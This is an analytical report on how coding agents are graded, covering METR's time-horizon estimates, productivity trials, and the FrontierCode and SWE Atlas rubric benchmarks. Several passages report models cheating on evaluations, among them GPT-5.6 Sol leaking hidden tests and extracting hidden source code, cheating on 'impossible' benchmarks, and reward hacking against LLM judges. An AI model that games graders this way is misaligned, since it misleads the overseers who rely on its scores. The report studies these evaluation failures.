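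Even if the gap did widen by 9.6 points a year, that does not necessarily mean maintainers became harder to satisfy. METR's corrected and uncorrected figures together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance by about 18. Relative to their averages of 58% and 34%, though, both rose by roughly half their average each year. If maintainers had kept accepting the same share of passing patches, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year just because more patches passed, which is slightly more than METR's estimate.

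### Time horizons under both graders

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve has this form:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

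The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which is 2^(a/b).

In the 2026 study, METR fitted this curve twice for each model, once to the test results and once to the maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench gives only a range for how long each task takes, so METR used the geometric mean of the range's two ends. A task listed as 15 minutes to an hour, for example, counts as √(15 × 60) = 30 minutes.

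| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the older version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The average difference is about 27 minutes. (METR's chart gives this figure in hours, which can't be right given the values for the five models.) For Sonnet 4.5, METR estimates that the overstatement is roughly sevenfold.

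A modest difference in success rates can change the horizon by a large factor, which is how a gap of 24 points can correspond to a factor of seven. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve each time a task gets four times as long, and a stricter grader cuts the odds to a quarter at every length. The horizon then shrinks to a sixteenth. If the odds halved with every doubling of length instead, the horizon would shrink only to a quarter. SWE-bench's tasks also cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extend the curves beyond most of the data to find some of these horizons.

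METR says it fitted the second curve to the maintainers' decisions and doesn't mention correcting for how strict they were. Without that correction, the 8-minute figure partly reflects their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches.

The gap between 8 and 50 minutes may also be smaller than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the gap between 8 and 50 minutes falls within that 2-to-30-minute range. However, Fithian's result comes from METR's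 task suite, and the curve for maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench could have a different shape.

The effect of a sevenfold overstatement on forecasts depends on whether the horizon based on tests and the horizon based on maintainers' decisions grow at the same rate. If both double every four months, maintainer acceptance lags by about 11 months. But if the maintainers' horizon doubled only every eight months, the sevenfold shortfall would grow to 56-fold in two years. METR's data can't distinguish these cases. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, and METR says this interval is hard to take seriously.

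The same problem affects METR's main chart of time horizons, because a program scores every task behind it. *Against the METR graph* argues that errors in such a benchmark can distort the trend as well as the level. It mainly criticizes the measurements of how long the tasks take humans. In one check, METR's own engineers finished issues from their codebase 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders whose times METR would normally use. If experts save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, the long tasks are shorter than METR assumes, and AI progress has been slower than the chart suggests.

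*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not fully test Witkin's kind of objection because it lacked the data to check whether stronger engineers had done the harder tasks. It also left the automatic scoring unchanged, so it can't show whether the trend would hold if humans graded the work.

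### A reanalysis that found no progress

The online post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a stronger conclusion from METR's acceptance rates, claiming that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

The post compared three descriptions of the five acceptance rates: METR's rising line, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a constant. It used leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each description to four of the models, predicts the fifth model's rate, and repeats this until each model has been left out once. The score is the average squared error, which the post calls a Brier score, so lower is better.

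| Description | Score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The typical errors, which are the square roots of the scores, differ by less than 1.5 points. With only five models, that difference is far too small to choose between the descriptions.

The method also puts the line at a disadvantage to a constant, which has no slope to estimate. Four of the five models came out between February and September 2025, and the other in June 2024. When the cross-validation leaves out the June 2024 model, it has to extend a line fitted to the other four back by eight months, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction.

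The size of this handicap follows from the release dates. Let r be the true yearly rise in the acceptance rate and s the typical distance of a model from the trend. The expected scores are then approximately:

constant: 1.25 × s² + 0.31 × r²

line: 2.4 × s²

METR's uncorrected figures imply a rise of about 12.5 points a year, and the line's score of 0.0129 implies that s is about 7 points. With these values, the expected scores are 0.012 for the constant and 0.013 for the line, so the constant would have the better expected score even if acceptance had risen as fast as METR estimated.

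The step has a different problem because only one model came out before it. When the cross-validation leaves that model out, no data remain to estimate the earlier level, and the post doesn't explain how this case was handled. The step was also chosen by looking at the same five points that were then used to test it.

Five data points can't show whether acceptance rose during 2025. The constant model did best, but taken literally it would also mean there was no improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large increase and the post suggests there may have been a step.

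In online discussions of the post, several readers objected that GPT-5, the only OpenAI model, lowers the end of the series, and that the Claude models alone show improvement. Others pointed out that an all-or-nothing verdict hides partial progress. One reader suspected a calculation error, since a line can always fit a set of points at least as well as a constant. That is true of the points used for fitting, but a line can predict a left-out point worse than a constant does.

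Some readers agreed with the post and attributed the improvement they had noticed to better tools around the models. METR's study can't test that, because all five models ran in the same scaffold.

### Horizons that depend on how one counts cheating

For newer models, how METR treats cheating can matter more than the difference between tests' and maintainers' judgments. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

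| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three rows cover the same attempts by the same model. A successful cheat resembles a false accept, and finding such cases requires examining how the agent got its result.

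Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and statistical settings. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The doubling time since 2024 changed less, from 109 days to 89. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting its curve-fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models approached the limit of the suite.

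METR published an update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

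These results show that good performance on checkable tasks doesn't fully carry over to work that people have to judge. But they don't measure the gap between two graders, because designing an evaluation is a different task from fixing a bug. A model could be worse at designing evaluations as well as facing a stricter grader.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the trend on real work is slower too. It cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October, when the length of research tasks that the company's AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them. OpenAI's data are more direct evidence about the trend than METR's five models provide, but they cover one company over four months. Staff may also give the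 models harder or vaguer work as the models improve, which would make the measured task length grow more slowly.

### Does the gap explain why AI slowed developers down?

METR's 2025 trial of developer productivity, the source of the 18 tasks in its first review study, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The slowdown surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR suggests that the gap between test results and maintainers' reviews makes the slowdown "slightly less surprising".

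Some arithmetic shows how the gap could turn an expected saving into a loss. Suppose a fix takes a developer 60 minutes to write. The developer asks an agent for a patch, spends 20 minutes reviewing it, and writes the fix from scratch if the patch is unusable. The time saved on average is:

time saved = share of usable patches × 60 − 20

The developer would expect to save about 15 minutes per task at METR's average test score of 58%, but to lose about 6 minutes per task at the uncorrected acceptance rate of 23%.

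The explanation has two weaknesses. The developers in the trial could decline to use AI, so a low acceptance rate would slow them down only if they kept misjudging when AI would help. They could also repair a flawed patch instead of starting again. The 15 pull requests in METR's 2025 review needed an estimated 42 minutes of repair on average, on tasks that had taken humans about 78 minutes. A developer starting from such a draft would lose time only if prompting, waiting and reading took more than about 36 minutes beyond the repair. For a 19% slowdown, they would have to take about 51 minutes. That is possible on unfamiliar code, but these developers knew their projects well.

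METR collected the data for a better calculation in its 2026 study. Maintainers recorded how long each review took and estimated how long they would need to write the patch themselves. In its account of the study, METR gives no results for either measure and suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch.

### METR's second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

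METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing:

- More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.
- Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.
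- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.
- Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record the time spent on a task.

An independent reanalysis supports the concern about missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back mostly tasks of that kind, the 6% estimate would be too low.

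METR now believes that recent models do speed developers up, by an amount this trial can't measure. How much an agent helps depends on how much usable work it produces and how long developers take to find it, and both can improve while tests still pass much more of the agent's work than maintainers would accept.

Some developers in the trial also told METR that their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in code quality or in how much documentation and testing they included. If developers accept lower quality when they use AI, part of the measured speedup comes from the lower standard. If they use the time saved to write better tests, the measured speedup understates the benefit of AI.

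### More code, but little more finished software

Field studies can follow what happens after code is written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

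These are the estimated multiples for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review and design. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by:

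growth = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, 2.8 times as much input raises the next stage's output by 24%. Unlimited input would raise it by just 26%, because the human part of the work limits output.

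A low acceptance rate fits this model, since reviewers spend effort on patches they then refuse. But by far the largest drop in the table is between lines and files, before a pull request exists, so reviewers' verdicts can't have caused it directly. Longer code for the same job or larger changes to each file could have caused it.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on three of them and hardly at all on the fourth, SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

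A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton uses data from inside companies. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, says a preliminary version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, AI increased the amount of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the study found no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48.

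Together these increases imply that about 1.8 times as many pull requests would be open at any time, since that number is roughly the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each stays open (1.23 × 1.49 ≈ 1.8).

More pull requests would lengthen the queue even if every one were perfect, so longer waits alone don't show that agents write worse code. The 35% rise in comments per pull request is more informative, because waiting doesn't generate comments. TechRadar also reports that AI-generated code needed substantially more corrections, which fits METR's finding that much working code still falls short of what reviewers want. However, larger pull requests would also attract more comments, and Jellyfish's earlier research found that AI-assisted ones contain 18% more code. Jellyfish's account of the preliminary paper also differs from TechRadar's, in that Jellyfish says quality did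 not seem to suffer.

Jellyfish suggests several other reasons why faster coding has not produced more features:

- Requirements, design decisions, deployment and coordination between teams may hold up the work more than coding does.
- Engineers may spend the time they save on tests, more thorough reviews or cleaning up old code.
- Companies may be using AI mostly for low-risk maintenance instead of new features.
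- The effects may take longer to appear than the study has been running.

To find out how much the quality of agents' code contributes to the delay, researchers could compare how many rounds of correction AI-assisted and human pull requests of the same size need in the same review queue. If both kinds needed the same number, quality would explain little of the delay.

Quality matters just as much when AI companies report their own output. Anthropic says its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output, though he notes that others at METR disagree. He assumes that a line of code is as good and concise as before 2025. If agents need twice as many lines for the same job, the 8-fold increase in code represents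 only a 4-fold increase in work.

Staff at Anthropic report even larger gains. Those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which describes METR's November 2026 investigation of the company. METR gathered these estimates through informal polls and interviews, and its first productivity trial had shown that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be unreliable.

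## Can reviewers' judgement be built into an automatic grader?

Reviewers' judgement can be partly built into an automatic grader. If maintainers write down in advance what would make them refuse a patch, programs and language models can check most of it. This grader can apply the maintainers' judgement repeatedly with little effort, but it can miss any fault they did not foresee. No one has yet shown that patches that pass would also satisfy a maintainer who did not help write the criteria.

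### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition's FrontierCode, launched in June 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to build reviewers' judgement into an automatic grader. Maintainers from 36 open-source repositories built its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The agent gets the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and a description of the change to make. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because Cognition expects an agent to work out from the codebase what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would.

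For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. The grader checks them in several ways:

- Hidden tests check that the patch behaves correctly. Other commands build the project and run its style checks.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix works.
- Limits on scope set which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can also check that a change stays inside a particular function.
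- If a patch solves the problem with a different design from the reference solution, a language model adapts the reference tests, or the patched code, so that the two fit together. The tests then run as usual.
- An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, compares the patch with written criteria for quality, such as following the project's conventions.

The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop a merge. A patch passes if it meets every blocker, and its score is the weight of all the criteria it meets as a share of the total weight. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. For example, if the blockers have a total weight of 8 and two other criteria have a weight of 1 each, a patch that meets all the blockers and one other criterion scores 90%.

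In practice, scores depend almost entirely on the blockers. Cognition (2026) reported on X that Claude Sonnet 5 passed 57.6% of the tasks and had an average score of 53.8%. Since failing patches score zero, its passing patches must have averaged about 93% (53.8 ÷ 57.6). The non-blocking criteria for readability and style therefore lowered its average score by only about four percentage points.

Two of these checks have inherent weaknesses. An agent's test fails on the original code if it calls a function that the patch introduces, even if it never checks the result. A language model that edits tests or code to make them fit each other could hide a fault or create one. But without such editing, a grader repeats the error of the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests accepted a helper function only if it had one particular name.

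Cognition tries to find such weaknesses before it accepts a task. The task's author first tries to get a bad solution past the grader, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference and checks that it passes. Cognition's agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. The author must write four more solutions of different quality to show that the scores spread out, and a Cognition researcher reviews the result.

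### Identical behaviour, different verdict

Cognition describes in detail one task from the C++ project jsonschema. The program prints warnings in many places. The maintainer wants them all to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and always writes to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

Some warnings are several lines long. One of the blockers requires the whole message to go through a single call, as in this shortened version:

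```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line only and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test that compares the output can't distinguish them. But the second works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` writes to standard error. If someone later changed the function to write to a log file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer wanted the function so that people could make such a change in one place.

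This objection is reasonable, and the agent had arguably been told to use the function, since the task description asks for all warnings to go through it. But the penalty is severe. A contributor could fix the calls in a few minutes, but FrontierCode gives the patch zero, the same score as a patch that doesn't compile.

### Scores at launch and since

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. Sampling error is also large with only 50 tasks, up to about ±9 points for a score of 13.4%.

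Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, introduced a harder version of the benchmark. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the task description mentions only one place.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
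|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 10 points on version 1.1 to about 28 on version 2.0. Stricter criteria evidently separate models that had looked similar, but the tasks also became larger, so the scores don't show how much of the drop in scores came from the criteria.

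In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, up from 60% at launch. Cognition says its audits often found edge cases that the merged code had overlooked, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the project. This fits METR's finding that maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged. A merged patch therefore may not meet a carefully written standard.

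### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Cognition claims that FrontierCode makes far fewer grading mistakes than its rivals, but describes the improvement in two ways. At the top of the launch post, it reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Further down, it reports 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks". Misclassifications include false rejects as well as false positives, which this report calls false accepts.

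Reducing false accepts by 81% can be a much smaller improvement than reducing all errors by 81%. Suppose an older benchmark wrongly accepts 10 of 100 patches and wrongly rejects 20. If a new grader makes 81% fewer false accepts but just as many false rejects, the total falls from 30 errors to about 22, a 27% reduction. If it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds, fewer than 6 remain. SWE-bench Pro is also an easy benchmark to improve on, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

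Defining an error is harder. Cognition says a grader should not penalise a correct solution. If "correct" means that the code behaves as it should, rejecting Opus 4.8's version of `LOG_WARNING()` was a false reject. If it means that the maintainer would merge the code, the rejection was right, but then the error rate depends on what maintainers would merge, and the rubric is Cognition's own description of that. Someone other than Cognition would have to decide which patches are good to avoid this circularity. The launch post says only that the figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts.

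Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the company's new model with the FrontierCode score in the opening lines. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from inspecting the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the scores but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent check.

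The results don't suggest that Cognition favours its own model, SWE-2, which came third on version 1.1 among the eight models that Cognition compares, and sixth on version 2.0. Cognition says it lets other model developers use the benchmark, so they could at least look for wrong verdicts on their own models' patches.

### A public alternative with deliberately broken code

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) also combine tests with rubrics, but they have published their tasks, grading software and instructions to the judge. They work for Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. The 284 tasks cover three kinds of work: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Professional engineers wrote the rubrics, three experts audited them, and the researchers dropped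 any item that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

The researchers grade the tests that an agent writes by running them twice. The tests must pass on the working code, then fail when the body of the function under test is replaced with a stub that does nothing. This is more demanding than FrontierCode's check on the original code because the function still exists, so a test that merely calls it will pass on the stub and be detected.

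In one task, from the document manager paperless-ngx, GPT-5.4 had to write tests for a function that applies a user's rules to incoming mail. The stub did nothing except return 0. GPT-5.4 chose a case in which every message was already marked as read, so the correct result was also 0, with no change to the mailbox. Its test therefore passed on both the stub and the real function. The reference solution's tests cover rules that delete or move messages, so the stub fails them.

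Replacing a whole function is still a crude way to check a test suite. Raghavendra and colleagues call it only a necessary signal, because a suite that fails when a function is missing may still pass when the function contains a wrong comparison. The Microsoft study of over-editing planted small bugs like this, and agents' tests missed about a third of them.

Tests alone do worst at grading refactoring. Since behaviour is supposed to stay the same, tests can check only that nothing broke and that any new interface works. They can't show whether the agent removed the duplicated code or left the old version beside the new one. With tests alone, every model would have passed 60 to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The share that met all the mandatory rubric items was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, depending on the model. For test writing, the difference between the broken-code check and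 the rubric was about 10 to 15 percentage points.

These gaps are similar in size to the 35 points between METR's test scores and its maintainers' raw acceptance rate, but they measure something else. In SWE Atlas, an LLM judge checks a list. A maintainer might accept a patch despite a missing item, or reject it for a reason that isn't on the list.

### How well do LLM judges agree with experts?

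Raghavendra and colleagues compared human and LLM verdicts on 200 rubric items. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.78, GPT-5 0.84 and Opus 4.5 0.88, so the researchers chose Opus 4.5 as their judge. If the correct answer were yes for half of the items, a kappa of 0.88 would correspond to agreement on 94% of all items.

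That is high, but each item is a narrow question, such as whether the patch moved a piece of code into a shared package, and errors add up when a patch must satisfy many items. If a judge wrongly rejected 6% of satisfied items and its mistakes were independent, a patch that met all ten mandatory items would pass only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). Mistakes probably cluster on a few ambiguous items, which would make the effect smaller.

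The judge's task is also easier than a reviewer's. Raghavendra and colleagues instruct it to decide only whether the patch meets the criterion, without making its own assessment of quality. The rubric already contains the expert judgement, and the model checks the patch against it. Good agreement on these items therefore doesn't show that a language model could decide by itself whether to merge a patch.

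Agreement can be much lower on broader questions. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the review by AI agents and a researcher agreed with the review by five engineers on 74% of the suspicious tasks, according to The Decoder. The agents and researcher judged 70% of the tasks broken and the engineers 87%, so the two reviews would have agreed on about 65% by chance. If the 74% refers to whether each task was broken, kappa is only about 0.26. This is only an indication of how much reviewers agree when they must weigh several faults, because they were judging tasks rather than patches and the agents did not decide alone.

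An automatic judge should be measured against how often experts agree with each other, because no judge can agree with two maintainers when they disagree. Maintainers' verdicts on merging vary, as METR's golden patches suggest, but Raghavendra and colleagues compare people only with models. Without a comparison between people, it's hard to say whether 0.88 is as good as a second engineer would do.

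Model judges can be consistent and still be wrong. Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 items. Different models agreed with each other much less, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 on another set of 1,306 verdicts. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from consistent differences in how models interpret a criterion, and averaging repeated verdicts from one model won't remove it. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to compare scores only if the same version of the same judge produced them.

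LLM judges are also known to favour longer answers, answers they read first, and text from their own model. Asking yes-or-no questions about one patch at a time avoids the order bias and probably reduces the length bias. Favouritism towards a judge's own model is harder to rule out in SWE Atlas, where a Claude model grades other Claude models. The comparison with human graders used answers by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but the published agreement figures pool the two, so they don't show whether Opus 4.5 graded its own answers more leniently. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score in the main results, at 43.5%, just ahead of Opus 4.7 at 41.9%, so any favouritism was not enough to put a Claude model first.

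### Can a model find the faults without a rubric?

Writing a rubric takes days of expert work for each task. A grader that found faults by itself would need far less expert time, and GitHub's ReviewBench measures how close AI reviewers are to doing this. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, AI reviewers comment on 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories, and the benchmark compares their comments with a golden set of known problems. GitHub collected candidates for this set from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models, then checked them against a common rubric.

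Two basic measures of a reviewer's performance are recall, the share of known problems it finds, and precision, the share of its comments that match a known problem. Suppose a pull request has 8 known problems and an AI reviewer makes 10 comments, 4 of which each match a different problem. Its recall is 50% and its precision is 40%. Some of the other 6 comments may identify real problems that nobody had listed, so GitHub has an AI judge assess them. If the judge accepts 3, precision rises to 70%.

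GitHub ranks systems mainly by recall on the known problems, which doesn't depend on the judge's opinion of new ones. It also uses tests with real users as the final measure of whether a change to its own review tool is an improvement. In those tests, an AI model still decides whether a comment led to a code change.

ReviewBench does not produce merge verdicts. A reviewer could find every problem in a pull request without knowing which ones a maintainer would accept. In FrontierCode, maintainers decide this in advance by marking criteria as blockers.

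### When the judge becomes a training reward

An automatic grader can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as tests already do. Tests don't reward an agent for writing documentation or reusing existing code. A rubric that rewarded both might fix some of the faults that lead maintainers to reject patches that pass the tests.

But training also rewards the bad attempts that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard task, 5 of which deserve to be merged, and the judge accepts all 5. If it also wrongly accepts 5% of the other 95, about half of the rewarded attempts are bad. Training reinforces the good and bad attempts alike, and if the bad ones are easier to produce, their share will grow. An error rate that hardly affects a ranking of models can therefore do damage in training, especially on tasks where good attempts are rare.

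In code, such an error might be a comment that falsely claims the code follows a convention, or documentation that contains the expected terms but explains nothing. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, as long as it occasionally produces such text and gets a reward for it.

Coding agents already exploit automatic graders. NIST, the US standards institute, cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The experiment concerns graders in general, so it doesn't show how often training against an LLM judge goes wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may similarly overfit to the vocabulary of SWE Atlas's rubric criteria, and ask developers not to use the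 benchmark as a target.

One test for overfitting is whether an improvement carries over to criteria that did not exist during training. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on FrontierCode 2.0, which came out seven weeks after SWE-2. It also scored 4.5 points higher on DeepSWE 1.1, which Cognition did not make. The improvement therefore does not seem to be specific to the criteria of FrontierCode 1.1, although this comparison would not reveal blind spots that both versions of FrontierCode share.

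Only people who look at the whole patch can find blind spots that the rubric and the judge share. A developer could give maintainers a random sample of patches that the grader accepted, some from before training and some from after, without saying which is which. If the maintainers reject a larger share of the later patches, the agent has partly learned to satisfy the grader. The developer would need about 100 patches from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 10% to 25%. METR's four maintainers reviewed more than that in 2026. The reviewers should not be the people who wrote the rubric, who would probably overlook the same faults again.
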